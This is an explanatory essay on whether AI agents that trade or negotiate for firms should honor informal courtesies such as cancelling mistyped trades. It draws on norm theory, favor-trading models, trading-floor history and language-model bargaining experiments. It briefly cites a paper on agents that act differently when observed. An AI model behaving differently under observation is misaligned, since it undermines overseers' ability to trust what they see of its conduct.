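# Should AI agents honor the informal courtesies that human counterparties extend each other?

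## What are informal courtesies between counterparties, and why do AI agents put them in question?

Informal courtesies between counterparties are unwritten practices in which people who trade or negotiate with each other give up gains that the law would let them take. For example, a dealer might cancel a trade that was plainly a typing error, a buyer might give a late supplier another week, or a negotiator in a stronger position might leave the other side with acceptable terms. Firms now use AI systems for some of this dealing. Very little research directly addresses whether those systems should show the same restraint, so most of the evidence comes from the theory of social norms, the history of electronic markets, contract law, and experiments in which language models bargain.

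Suppose a bond dealer means to offer bonds with a face value of $1 million at 101, which is 101% of face value, or $1,010,000. The dealer types 10.1 instead, offering the same bonds for $101,000. A human buyer who sees the offer will usually guess what happened and call the dealer. An automated buyer that compares each offer with its own estimate of value may accept it, and its firm then gains $909,000 at the dealer's expense.

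Buyer and dealer are each other's counterparties: a counterparty is the other side of a trade, contract or negotiation. A principal is the person or firm for whom an agent acts, and an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a principal, such as bidding or accepting terms, without approval of each step. Forbearance is the act of not taking a gain that one could lawfully take. A courtesy is forbearance that has become a shared habit, an unwritten practice of giving up a lawful gain at a counterparty's expense in the expectation that others would do the same. (Whether the law really would let the buyer keep bonds bought at 10.1 is less certain than it looks, because courts sometimes release a party whose error the other side knew about. For now, suppose that it would.)

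### What makes a practice a courtesy

The most important part of the definition is the expectation about others, which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri analyzes in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On Bicchieri's account, a rule is a social norm in a population only if enough members know that it exists and which situations it covers. They must also prefer to follow it, provided that they hold two beliefs. The first, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people expect them to follow it and may punish them if they do not. The situations must also involve both a conflict of interest and a chance of joint gain.

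In the bond market, the population is bond dealers, and the rule might be "let the other side out of a trade at a plainly mistyped price". Dealers who follow the rule believe, from what they have seen, that other dealers let each other off, and that those dealers would think badly of anyone who kept the bonds. If they lost either belief, they would no longer prefer to follow the rule. A single mistyped offer only moves money from one dealer to another, so the joint gain has to come over many trades, because every dealer will mistype a price some day.

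Bicchieri's account can be put as a change in how a dealer ranks four outcomes.

| Outcome | Dealer with narrow self-interest | Dealer who follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both forbear | Second | Best |
| This dealer takes, the other forbears | Best | Third |
| Both take | Third | Second |
| This dealer forbears, the other takes | Worst | Worst |

A self-interested dealer does better by taking, whatever the other dealer does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each choose sensibly end up worse off than if both had held back. A dealer who follows the norm does best to hold back if the other dealer does, and to take if the other takes. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, pointed out that there are then two stable outcomes, in which either everyone follows the norm or nobody does. A courtesy can therefore collapse just because people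 stop expecting it of each other, even if nobody changes their mind about whether it was a good one.

This sets a courtesy apart from laws and written exchange rules. A law is an explicit rule that the state sets and backs with formal penalties. A written exchange rule works in much the same way within a market. For example, *11891. General*, a rule of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, counts a trade as "clearly erroneous" when any of its terms, such as the price or the number of shares, contains an obvious error. Under the same rule, a member who refuses to carry out a final ruling commits an offense against fair trading. Where such a rule applies, an official decides what happens to the trade, so the outcome does not depend on the buyer's courtesy.

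A convention also differs from a courtesy, because nobody gains by breaking it. Dealers quote bonds as a percentage of face value because other dealers do, and quoting another way would only cause confusion. Conventions still affect courtesies, because conflicting conventions lead to errors that a counterparty may be asked to excuse. In Euromoney's *Little slip, big mistake*, a bank's head of bond trading described using six electronic platforms, on which an order for $1 million might be entered as "1", "1000", "1m" or "1mm". One of the bank's traders had tried to buy $100,000 of bonds and bought $100 million.

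A courtesy can also rest on personal moral conviction, which does not depend on what anyone else does. Bicchieri's test is whether a person could use other people's behavior as an excuse. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying dues that everyone has stopped paying, but "the others did it too" does not excuse serious harm. A dealer who would return the bonds even if every rival kept them is acting on conviction. A review of Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the case of a custom, in which many people do the same thing for separate private reasons. If each dealer cancelled mistyped trades only out of fear of a lawsuit, that would be a custom. Real practices are often mixtures of these, and an outsider who sees only the trades cannot easily tell which are present.

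Social norms also differ between groups. FX Markets' *Retail vs professional* describes a blip that fed a wrong rate into currency dealers' pricing engines. According to the article, professionals would "stand back from that price" and amend or cancel the trade, but the position was less clear among retail traders, many of whom would probably refuse. An agent that had learned the norm from one group would therefore misapply it when dealing with the other.

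### Three kinds of courtesy

Dealers who quote prices to each other all day depend on a certain amount of good faith. A quoted price stands until the dealer changes it, so anyone who hears the news first can trade against the old price. Traders call this sniping, and refraining from it is a typical courtesy among dealers. Johnson, in *Discourse Ethics for Debt Markets*, argues that norms of sincerity, reciprocity and charity were implicit in historical financial markets, but this is a theorist's reading and does not establish how often dealers followed those norms. In guidelines from 2010, the New York Fed named trust, honesty and good faith as aids to a smoothly working currency market, and extended the standard to electronic dealing. Such guidance is better evidence of what people thought dealers ought to do than of what dealers did.

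Courtesy toward someone who has erred is easier to see, because someone has to ask for it. Paradigm's *Trade Error FAQ*, written for users of a trading network for institutions, defines a trade error as a good-faith mistake in the terms of a trade, which excludes carelessness and regret after the market has moved. The user should contact the other side immediately, and Paradigm encourages everyone to act reasonably, but the counterparty is "well within their right to decline". This is a clear example of a courtesy, because people ask for it and expect it but cannot enforce it. Lambert (2021) wrote in *Citi's "Fat Finger" Problem and What it Means for FX* that currency dealers rewrite mistaken trades more often than outsiders realize, often because both sides recognize the mistake and are happy to correct it.

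People do not always behave so well. *'Big Figure' Jumps Cause Hiccups On Reuters Dealing 2000-2 Service* describes a day in the 1990s when an electronic system showed the sterling rate against the German mark far above the real market. Human traders in London traded on the wrong quotes, and one user described "10 minutes of sheer pandemonium". The buyer who phones about the bonds illustrates a tendency that people in the trade describe, but their anecdotes don't measure how strong it is.

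Restraint in negotiation means not pressing an advantage as far as possible. A purchasing manager who learns that a supplier is desperate for cash may choose not to push for the lowest price the supplier could bear. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on someone's behalf, includes a scripted opponent without this restraint. Once the agent reveals the worst price its principal would accept, the script offers exactly that price and holds to it. People appear to be gentler, at least in the laboratory. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), human players consistently proposed fair trades although they had no explicit incentive to. The study offers one plausible explanation, that the players believed they were facing other people who cared about fairness. Prudence would also explain some of this behavior, since a greedy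 proposal is more likely to be refused, and fair offers in a game are limited evidence that people would forgive a late delivery.

### What changes when software replaces a person

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* that AI agents already bargain over schedules, customer service and purchases with very little supervision. A simple, older trading program that buys anything priced below its estimate cannot tell a typing error from a bargain unless a programmer has added a check, but an agent built on a language model can often work out that 10.1 should have been 101. Because the agent can recognize the slip and take the money anyway, whoever designs or instructs it has a real choice about whether it should show restraint.

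Fast trading makes courtesy more expensive. Suppose the automated buyer takes the bonds at 10.1 and sells them a second later at 101, and the dealer then calls to ask for the trade back. If the buyer still held the bonds, cancelling would cost it only the windfall. Because it has sold them, it would have to buy replacements at the market price. FX Markets gives this as a reason a trader would refuse to cancel a deal: an algorithm may have already covered the trade elsewhere. Even a willing counterparty may be too slow. When the bank in Euromoney's account telephoned about its $100 million purchase, the counterparty's trader had not heard of the deal because a machine had executed it. The two sides resolved the matter, but the market had moved by then, and the bank put its loss at about $50,000.

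A trader who keeps a windfall on a bad afternoon has behaved badly once, but a firm that runs the same agent in ten thousand negotiations repeats its decision about courtesy in all of them. Scale can also favor courtesy. A check that stops any purchase at a tenth of the market price applies equally to strangers and friends, without the fatigue or greed that can affect a person's judgment.

Many electronic markets also hide who is trading, so a dealer may have no way to call the buyer directly. On Paradigm's network, a user who makes an error in a trade with an anonymous counterparty has to ask the staff for help, and the staff may choose to pass on the request as a courtesy.

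A principal usually states an agent's objective in terms of money. If the instruction is to buy bonds as cheaply as possible, the mistyped offer is the best one the agent will see all year, and passing it up counts as a $909,000 loss. The dealer's goodwill counts only if someone has put a value on it. A human buyer may have the same written instructions, but also knows many things nobody wrote down, including what the boss would be ashamed to read about in the newspaper.

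People honor these courtesies largely to avoid embarrassment. Bicchieri lists gossip, ridicule, blacklisting and ostracism among the informal punishments that sustain norms, and notes that guilt and shame can enforce them when nobody is watching. An AI agent has no social ties to the dealers and no career in the trade to protect. Blacklisting can still hurt its principal if the other dealers know who the principal is, but in an anonymous market they may not.

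None of this shows that AI agents actually take every advantage they can. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* describes its scripted opponent as deliberately harsher than current language models, which frequently fail to exploit a weakness they know about. That is some comfort to the people who bargain against them, but failing to take an advantage isn't a courtesy unless the agent chose not to take it. A more capable model may also exploit weaknesses that current models don't.

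The effect on human habits could matter more than any single trade. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* raises the possibility that repeated dealings with highly extractive agents would weaken people's own norms of fairness. The experiment did not test this, but Bicchieri's account would predict it, because people have less reason to show restraint as they see fewer counterparties doing so.

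### Three questions in one

Whether AI agents should honor these courtesies is really three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Some courtesies may not deserve respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against assuming that a norm exists because it does some good, since many harmful or inefficient norms persist. Dealers who forgive each other's typing errors probably do their customers no harm, but when dealers decline to undercut each other as a courtesy, their customers get worse prices. Deciding which courtesies to keep therefore requires asking who benefits from them.

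These courtesies also raise the question of who may decide to pay for them. The $909,000 in the bond example would go to the buyer's firm, or perhaps to the pension savers whose money the firm manages. A trader or an agent who waives it is being generous with other people's money. The principal might have approved this in advance, or might be furious.

Last, it is unclear whether anyone can make an agent follow a courtesy that nobody has written down. The agent would need to know what people in a given market do and what they expect of each other, and forbearance leaves few records to learn from. Agents may also develop habits of their own. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) reviews research in which artificial agents that interact repeatedly develop norms that no one designed, through imitation, reward and punishment. Such norms might resemble the manners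 of bond dealers, but nothing guarantees that they will.

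## Why do competitors extend courtesies at all?

The buyer who lets a bond dealer out of a trade at 10.1 gives up $909,000. The buyer may simply be generous, but economists offer a self-interested explanation, that it forgives this mistake because it expects to make one some day and will want the favor returned. They use the theory of repeated games, which studies what self-interested players do when they meet repeatedly and can remember how the other side behaved. None of the papers that built the theory of favors looked at traders forgiving each other's errors, so they can show when self-interest could sustain such a courtesy, but not whether it does in practice.

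### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two dealers trade with each other once per period. In each period, one of them makes a mistake with probability p, and each is equally likely to make it. The other dealer can gain G by holding the dealer who made it to the trade, which costs that dealer L. Both dealers value a dollar next period at δ dollars today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. (It can also stand for the chance that they will meet again.) If either dealer ever keeps the gain from the other's mistake, neither forgives a mistake again.

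A dealer who notices the other's mistake has to compare G today with the value of future forgiveness. In each later period this dealer will err with probability p/2, and forgiveness will then save it L. The other dealer will err with the same probability, and forgiveness will then cost this dealer G. On average the arrangement is worth (p/2) × (L − G) per period, and adding up all the later periods multiplies that by δ/(1−δ). Holding back pays when

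G ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] × (p/2) × (L − G).

Suppose G is 100, L is 150 and p is 0.1, so the arrangement is worth 2.5 per period. If δ is 0.99, the multiplier is 99 and the right side is 247.5, which is more than G, so the dealer holds back. If δ is 0.9, the multiplier is 9 and the right side is 22.5, which is less than G, so the dealer takes the money. The dealer's choice changes at a δ of about 0.976, which corresponds to expecting roughly 40 more meetings.

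Even the patient dealer would keep a freak windfall of 300, because future forgiveness is worth only 247.5 to it. But deterring a dealer from taking the usual 100 doesn't require permanent punishment. At a δ of 0.99, withholding forgiveness for 52 periods would be enough.

The example works only because the mistake costs one dealer more than the other gains. In the bond trade both amounts are $909,000. When L equals G, the right side is zero no matter how patient the dealers are. Over a long career, each dealer would gain about as much from the other's mistakes as it lost from its own, so a truce would gain them nothing. The courtesy therefore needs some explanation beyond the fact that every dealer will mistype a price some day.

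Risk aversion could be one reason competitors extend courtesies. A trader who might be fired over a $909,000 loss would not benefit equally from a windfall of the same size. In *Favor-trading with Concave Utility Functions*, Kalla (2010) studied players who value an extra dollar more when they have less, and whose gifts cost the giver as much as the recipient gains. These players could sustain some exchange of favors at any level of patience, but the favors might have to be tiny. In one of Kalla's numerical examples, splitting each windfall equally required a discount factor of at least 0.78. Cancelling a trade gives back the whole windfall, which is harder to sustain than a small gift.

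A large firm that makes thousands of trades also has little reason to fear a single bad trade, although its traders may. If an AI agent replaces the trader, nobody's job depends on that trade in the same way, and part of the reason for mutual forgiveness may disappear. The alternative explanation for forgiveness is that the two sides have other business at stake, which matters even more when one of them rarely makes mistakes.

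### Favors that the other side cannot see

Both dealers in the example know that a mistake happened and whether it was forgiven. Restraint in negotiation is harder to observe. A supplier may never learn that the purchasing manager could have pushed the price lower, and a manager who claims to have no room for generosity may be lying.

Much of the theory of favors deals with this problem. In *Trading Favors* (2001), the economist Markus Möbius modelled two players who get random chances to help each other, where only the player with the chance knows about it. Olszewski and Safronov (2018) credit Möbius with bringing a version of "chip strategies" into this setting. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, explain how the chips work. Each player starts with the same number. A player who does a favor receives a chip from the other,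 and players do no favors for a partner who has run out. Nobody has to prove that they had no chance to help, because a player who never helps will soon run out of chips and get no help. The players can't start with too many chips, since someone with many has little reason to earn another.

Strict counting wastes opportunities to help. In the simplest arrangement that Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell consider, a player who has done one favor does no more until the other returns it, even if all the chances to help fall to the same player for a long time. Players will keep to this arrangement only if their discount factor is at least 1/(1 + p(m − 1)), where p is each player's chance per period of being able to help and m is the average benefit from each dollar given. If p is 0.25 and m is 1.5, the threshold is about 0.89. The threshold falls as p or m rises, so players need less patience when favors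 come up more often or create more value.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell found that patient players can do better if the debt shrinks whenever a period passes without a favor. The creditor then has a reason to keep doing small favors, to stop the debt from fading. Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, reached a related result in a model where chances to do favors can arise at any moment. In the best arrangements, a player with a large claim on the other earns less for each further favor, and a player who is behind gradually recovers while no favors pass between them, which Hauser and Hopenhayn call forgiveness. They calculated that the two features together allow considerably higher payoffs than one-for-one exchange.

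Software could easily keep an exact record of every concession, but these results suggest that an agent could do better for its principal by letting old debts fade than by insisting on exact repayment. However, the players in these models recognize favors when they receive them, and a supplier who doesn't know that a buyer went easy on it won't know there is a favor to return.

### Favors among strangers

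In a large market, two dealers may not meet again for months, but other dealers can still return a favor. Kandori, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with the member's behavior. A dealer who kept a windfall would lose its good standing, and dealers it had never wronged would stop forgiving its errors. Such labels are easy to maintain on a crowded exchange floor but much harder to maintain when trading is anonymous.

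Cooperation can survive without labels through a crude method that economists call contagion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe it in *Sustaining Cooperation*, and Kandori also analyzed it. A dealer whose counterparty refuses to cancel a mistaken trade starts refusing others, who do the same in turn, until the refusals reach the firm that started them. The prospect of this may deter the first refusal. But a single misunderstanding could set off the same spread, and in a big anonymous market the firm responsible might not feel the effects for years.

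In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximize their own points in four games of this kind, including the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One game, no further dealings | 0.07 |
| Same players meet repeatedly | 0.59 |
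| New partners each round, who can see each other's recent record | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners added | 0.23 |

The last row is odd because the extra history should, in theory, help players distinguish unprovoked cheating from punishment for cheating. The models may not have handled the longer records well. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

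*CoopEval* also simulated competition by letting the better-scoring models gradually replace the others. Cooperation almost vanished when players met only once, but rose to nearly the maximum when the same players met repeatedly. So competitive pressure need not destroy restraint if partners expect to meet again. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have since had several successors, so the exact scores matter less than the difference in cooperation between one-time and repeated play.

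Gossip might narrow that gap. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), AI agents could comment publicly on how others had behaved, and they mostly wrote negative comments about a greedy player. In a game with no fixed end, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner cooperated every time, while those running on LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time with access to the same kind of gossip. A market that relied on reputation to keep agents courteous would therefore depend heavily on which models its members used. In both studies the agents played abstract games for points, so the results may not apply to decisions such as whether to cancel a bond trade.

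### When one side makes fewer mistakes

So far each side has been equally likely to err. Suppose now that one of the dealers uses a machine that seldom mistypes anything, while the other is still a person at a keyboard. The machine's owner will often have to forgive and will rarely need forgiveness. It holds back only if

G ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] × (p_machine × L − p_human × G).

If the machine errs with probability 0.01 per period and the human with probability 0.09, the bracket is 1.5 − 9, or −7.5. The arrangement loses the owner money in an average period, so no amount of patience makes it worthwhile, although the human would want to continue. The next table gives the value of future forgiveness to each side when δ is 0.99. A dealer holds back if its figure is at least 100.

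| Who is dealing | Error rates | Value to first dealer | Value to second dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.05 and 0.05 | 247.5 | 247.5 |
| Machine and human | 0.04 and 0.06 | 0 | 495 |
| Machine and human | 0.01 and 0.09 | −742.5 | 1,237.5 |
| Two machines | 0.01 and 0.01 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

With these numbers, the courtesy breaks down once the machine makes fewer than about 44% of the mistakes, which does not require a huge difference in skill. If both sides use machines, they are equal again, but the courtesy still does not return because mistakes are now so rare that neither side expects to need forgiveness soon. Faster trading could offset this by fitting more dealings, and so more mistakes, into each year.

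The owner's mistakes may also be rarer but larger. A corrupted price feed, like the one in FX Markets' account, can affect many quotes before anyone notices. If the machine's errors cost its owner about 1,000 each instead of 150, the owner would have reason to hold back again, even at an error rate of 0.01. The human would then have to pass up much larger windfalls in return, and people may be less forgiving toward a machine than toward a colleague.

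Other business with the human can also give the owner a reason to hold back. Suppose that business earns the owner v per period, and the owner loses it by keeping a windfall. The bracket becomes v − 7.5, and the owner holds back if v is at least about 8.5. That is less than a tenth of the windfall, so even a modest customer can be worth treating well. But v is close to zero if the human cannot tell whom to blame or the owner can easily find another customer.

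*Management Rotation as a Mechanism to Support Favor Exchanges in Organizations* (Argyres and Zanarone, 2026) derives the same inequality for two managers in one company, where one manager's division needs help more often than the other's. It shows that if the managers can pay each other, only their combined gain matters. In the machine example, the combined gain is 5 per period, or 495 over the future, well above the 100 needed. If the human paid the machine's owner between about 8.5 and 11.5 per period, both would have reason to keep the arrangement going, though it would be more like an insurance policy than a courtesy.

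Companies often forbid such payments between divisions, so Argyres and Zanarone propose rotating managers so that the one who usually helps gets a turn at receiving help. A manager at a Chinese builder of power stations told interviewers that one reason it has fewer disputes is that people there change roles every two or three years. Rival firms can't exchange error rates this way, but a firm that sells in one market and buys in another may both extend the courtesy and receive it.

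Differences in size can have a similar effect. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* models two traders, the smaller of which has more incentive to cheat because it has less future business to lose and a larger partner to take from. A small firm with an accurate machine would have reason to keep a windfall from a big, error-prone bank because of both its size and its machine's accuracy.

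### What self-interest leaves out

Self-interest alone does not explain whether restaurant customers return money that isn't theirs. If it did, they would keep money from anyone they did not expect to meet again, and larger sums would tempt them more, but neither is quite true. In *A field experiment on dishonesty* (Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek, 2021), waiters at two Czech restaurants gave 219 diners too much change, either 20 crowns (about €0.80) or 100 crowns (about €4). Overall, 70% of the diners gave it back.

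| Excess change | One-time customers who returned it | Repeat customers who returned it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 crowns | 61% | 63% |
| 100 crowns | 71% | 100% |

The repeat customers' behavior fits the theory of favors fairly well, at least for the larger sum. The one-time customers' behavior doesn't, although some may have planned to come back. The amount also had the opposite effect from what we would expect based on the worked example. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people find it harder to think well of themselves after keeping a larger sum, but a larger sum is also easier to notice.

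The result varies a good deal from place to place. *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013) reports the original Israeli experiment, in which 128 of 192 customers kept the money, although there too repeat customers and people given the larger sum were more likely to return it. A diner facing a waiter over a few euros is also in a very different position from a trader with a firm's money at stake. These experiments are better evidence that conscience matters to people than that it would lead them to return a $909,000 windfall.

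Punishment is also hard to explain by self-interest alone. A dealer who blacklists a rival gives up profitable trades, and most of the benefit goes to everyone else in the market. Elster (1989), in *Social Norms and Economic Theory*, observed that the ordinary people who enforce social norms do not always do so out of self-interest. Bowles and Gintis (2001), in *Social Capital and Community Governance*, list trust, concern for one's associates and a willingness to punish offenders among the behaviors that seem to conflict with the standard economic assumption that individuals are selfish. Some of the enforcement in a human market comes from people who punish simply because they are angry.

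AI agents could have substitutes for some of this. Habit is the easiest to replace, because a designer can make an agent cancel obvious mistakes without weighing the gain each time. A concern for fairness could come from training or from the principal's instructions, but when Tewolde and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning in *CoopEval*, they almost never found a dislike of unequal outcomes or a wish to conform to social norms among the reasons given. The models mostly cited their own payoffs, as one would expect from agents told to maximize points. This is weak evidence of how they would act under instructions that focus less on payoffs, but many firms will give their agents instructions with a similar focus.

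Shame has no obvious replacement, but designers can make it less necessary by having agents commit in advance. *CoopEval* tested two ways to do this. In one, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, and which could cooperate only if the others had handed over theirs too. In the other, they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions. The average score was 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, both higher than for repeated play, and neither method required the players to meet again. Two firms could similarly agree that their agents will cancel each other's obvious mistakes, but they would first have to define "obvious", which dealers who rely on courtesy can leave to judgment.

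## What did courtesy do on trading floors, and what happened when machines took over?

Self-interest can sustain a courtesy when the same people keep meeting and remember who behaved badly. Trading floors and bank dealing rooms met both conditions, and a few researchers spent time with the people who worked there. Economists later measured how trading costs changed when exchanges moved those people around or replaced them with machines. They learned a lot about the value of relationships but less about courtesy, because price records don't show why a trader held back.

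### Manners in the pits and the dealing rooms

The sociologist Mitchel Abolafia spent years observing Wall Street's stock, bond and futures markets for his book *Making Markets*. In an article about the book for the University at Albany, Rebecca Goldstein describes a perpetual tension in these markets between short-term self-interest and long-term self-restraint. Abolafia argues in his essay "Markets as Cultures" that traders who deal with each other repeatedly develop shared understandings. They use these understandings to pursue their own interests, but the understandings also limit what they will consider doing.

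In Chicago's futures pits, traders made deals by shouting or using hand signals, and each side recorded the deal on its own ticket. In *Humming the Wedding March*, an essay on Caitlin Zaloom's study of the pits, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recalls being told that the two tickets disagreed in 5–10% of cases at the Chicago Board of Trade in the late 1990s. Traders usually settled the mismatch quickly by splitting the difference. A trader could have thrown away the ticket for a deal that had gone bad and denied making it, and the exchange's video recordings often would not have disproved the denial. MacKenzie reports that this was very rare, because nobody would trade again with a known cheat, but he gives no count.

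This courtesy suited the pits unusually well because mistakes were frequent, both sides made them, and the two traders would meet again in the pit the next day. Neither could be sure who had made the error, and arguing would have wasted both traders' time. None of this holds when a dealer types 10.1 instead of 101. Everyone can see whose mistake it was and how much it is worth.

Pit traders did larger favors too. A trader might take on a position that would probably lose money to help a broker fill a customer's order at a reasonable price, and expect a good share of the broker's more attractive orders later. The written rules made such favors harder to repay, because a broker who received several equal bids had to trade with whoever shouted first. But MacKenzie points out that a broker could easily fail to hear someone, so brokers sometimes repaid favors with trades that should have gone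 to others in the pit.

Currency dealers at different banks often never met, but they typed messages to each other all day. *Global Microstructures*, by Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, describes how these dealers traded, drawing on observation, interviews and transcripts from global investment banks. In one transcript from November 1996, a London dealer asks a Zurich dealer for a price on $10 million against Swiss francs, without revealing whether London wants to buy or sell. Zurich offers to buy dollars at 1.4062 francs and sell them at 1.4067, and London buys. The gap between the two prices was worth 5,000 francs on $10 million.

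Under an informal code, dealers expected each other to answer almost instantly, to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices narrow, and to quote a price even when they stood to lose by it. In an example from the code of conduct of the dealers' international association, a caller who has just agreed an option trade asks the other dealer for a price in another currency. The dealer has nothing to offer, so the caller complains about the lack of reciprocity, cancels the first trade and declares the relationship finished. This teaching example is good evidence of what dealers thought they owed each other, but we can't infer much from it about how often they enforced those obligations.

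This code was harsher on mistakes than one might expect. A dealer who quoted a wrong price had to honor it if the caller accepted within about two seconds, unless the dealer interrupted first. This is compatible with Lambert's remark that currency dealers often rewrite mistaken trades, since a dealer who is bound by a trade can still ask the caller to change it. An agent would need to know both the rule and the practice, or it could wrongly conclude that dealers never forgive mistakes or that they are obliged to.

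Dealers could also refrain from trading on an out-of-date quote. In another transcript, a caller in Milan asks Zurich for a price on $5 million, then goes silent because the caller's customer has not decided. When the Zurich dealer complains, the caller apologizes and types "my risk", which releases Zurich from the price. Once the customer is ready, the caller asks for a new price. Zurich's new price for buying dollars is 0.0001 francs lower, and the caller sells at that price. If Zurich would have honored the old quote, the release cost the caller's side about 500 francs. The sacrifice was small and followed a complaint, but the evidence is a record of an actual trade rather than someone's recollection of how dealers behaved.

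### How a specialist could keep brokers honest

On the New York Stock Exchange, each stock traded at one spot on the floor, where a trader called a specialist was responsible for keeping the market orderly. Floor brokers brought their customers' orders there. The specialist's main worry was adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who is acting on better information. For instance, a broker might sell to the specialist for a client who knew the price was about to fall, and pass the order off as routine.

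In 1992 Benveniste, Marcus and Wilhelm published a model in which the specialist can punish brokers who use private information against him. Battalio, Ellul and Jennings (2005), in *Reputation Effects in Trading on the New York Stock Exchange*, explain that the argument depends on who pays for the specialist's losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 equally active brokers trade with one specialist, and one of them uses private information to make $1,000 at the specialist's expense. A specialist who cannot punish anyone recovers the money by quoting slightly worse prices to all 40. The broker responsible pays $25 of this and keeps $975. The other 39 have the same incentive, and if all 40 act on it, each gains $1,000 and pays $1,000 in worse prices.

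A specialist who recognizes the broker can instead recover the whole $1,000 from that broker, by offering worse prices in future or by refusing to fill large orders at the quoted price. The broker then no longer profits from exploiting private information, so the specialist loses less and can quote better prices to everyone, including investors who have never been on the floor. Rewards can also work, as in a related 1993 model by Chan and Weinstein in which specialists tell cooperative brokers about other orders waiting to trade.

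This is the best theoretical argument that restraint between traders benefits the public, but it covers more than courtesy. A broker who disguises an urgent order as a routine one is deceiving the specialist, and most people would object to that even in a market with no informal courtesies. Courtesy covers the milder cases, where the broker could have kept quiet and taken the profit but speaks up instead.

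### Stocks that changed rooms

Battalio and colleagues tested whether these relationships affected prices. The exchange's floor had several rooms, and six times between June 1999 and April 2003 the exchange moved groups of stocks from one room to another. The reasons, such as mergers between specialist firms and the opening of a new room, had nothing to do with how well the stocks had been trading. The specialist moved with the stocks, but brokers tended to work in a single room and mostly stayed behind. In the two weeks before a move, about 36 brokers traded the average stock. Only 4.7% of them, fewer than two, also traded it in the two weeks after.

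The researchers compared the effective spread of each stock that moved with that of a similar stock that didn't. The effective spread is roughly the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it again. From five days before the move to 27 days after, the spread on stocks that moved was on average about 5 basis points (0.05% of the share price) higher than on their matches. At the average price of $26.80, that is a little over one cent a share, or 19% of the usual spread of about seven cents. The median difference was only about 2 basis points, so a minority of stocks must have seen much bigger increases. Among stocks where private information was a greater danger, the median increase was 7 to 11 basis points.

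These figures come from a draft, but the version that Battalio and colleagues published in 2007 reports the same pattern.

Costs began to rise about seven weeks before the move, while the specialist and the brokers were still dealing with each other every day. The theory of repeated games would predict this, because a broker who will soon stop dealing with a specialist has less reason to hold back. But the brokers would have to have known about the move well in advance, and Battalio and colleagues could find no official public announcement of one. After the move, costs took about eight weeks to return to normal. Fear of punishment cannot explain that delay, since the specialist could punish the new brokers from the first day. The researchers attribute it to the time it takes to build a reputation. The few brokers who had moved with the stock did pay less than the newcomers, especially in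 the first few days.

Despite the wider spreads, revenue per trade hardly changed for specialists and others who supplied prices, when measured against the price five minutes later. This suggests that the extra charge only made up for extra losses to better-informed traders.

This fits with the idea that brokers had been passing up profits they could have made at the specialist's expense. But a specialist who has dealt with a broker for years also knows which of the broker's orders are risky to fill, and can offer better prices on the rest. That would make trading cheaper even if the broker never passed up a profit. The study therefore shows that relationships were worth about a cent a share, and that courtesy accounts for some unknown part of it.

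### An emptier floor

People on the floor took part in more than half of the New York Stock Exchange's trading volume at the start of 1999 and less than 10% by the middle of 2007. The decline was steepest when the exchange introduced its Hybrid market, between October 2006 and January 2007. Hybrid raised the limit on orders that computers could execute automatically from 1,099 shares to one million. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, compared 500 stocks on the exchange with 500 similar stocks on its electronic rival, Nasdaq. The floor's share of volume fell from 15% in the month before each stock joined Hybrid to 11% in the month after. Trading became faster but more expensive, and the higher costs persisted.

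Trading costs rose even when both sides of a trade were on the floor, and so did the part of those costs that reflects adverse selection. Hendershott and Moulton took this as a sign that floor traders were cooperating less. It might also mean that machines had taken the easy orders and left people with the risky ones.

The exchange closed its floor in 2020 because of COVID-19, and from March 23 all trading was electronic. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) found that spreads widened and prices became less accurate compared with stocks that the closure did not affect. Pricing errors grew by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The researchers also studied two partial reopenings and concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. In the university's article, Roesch added that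 clients can give a human broker some latitude to act for them. Only the information sharing might be a courtesy between brokers, since the latitude comes from a broker's own client.

In the closing auction, however, which sets each stock's final price, outsiders were better off without the floor, because it gave its members a privilege. Most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could add or cancel orders until seconds before the close at 4:00. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that with the floor shut, orders the exchange had matched by 3:55 made up 84% of the eventual volume, up from 56%, and the price the exchange indicated then was about 31% closer to the final price. Both improvements disappeared when the floor reopened in May.

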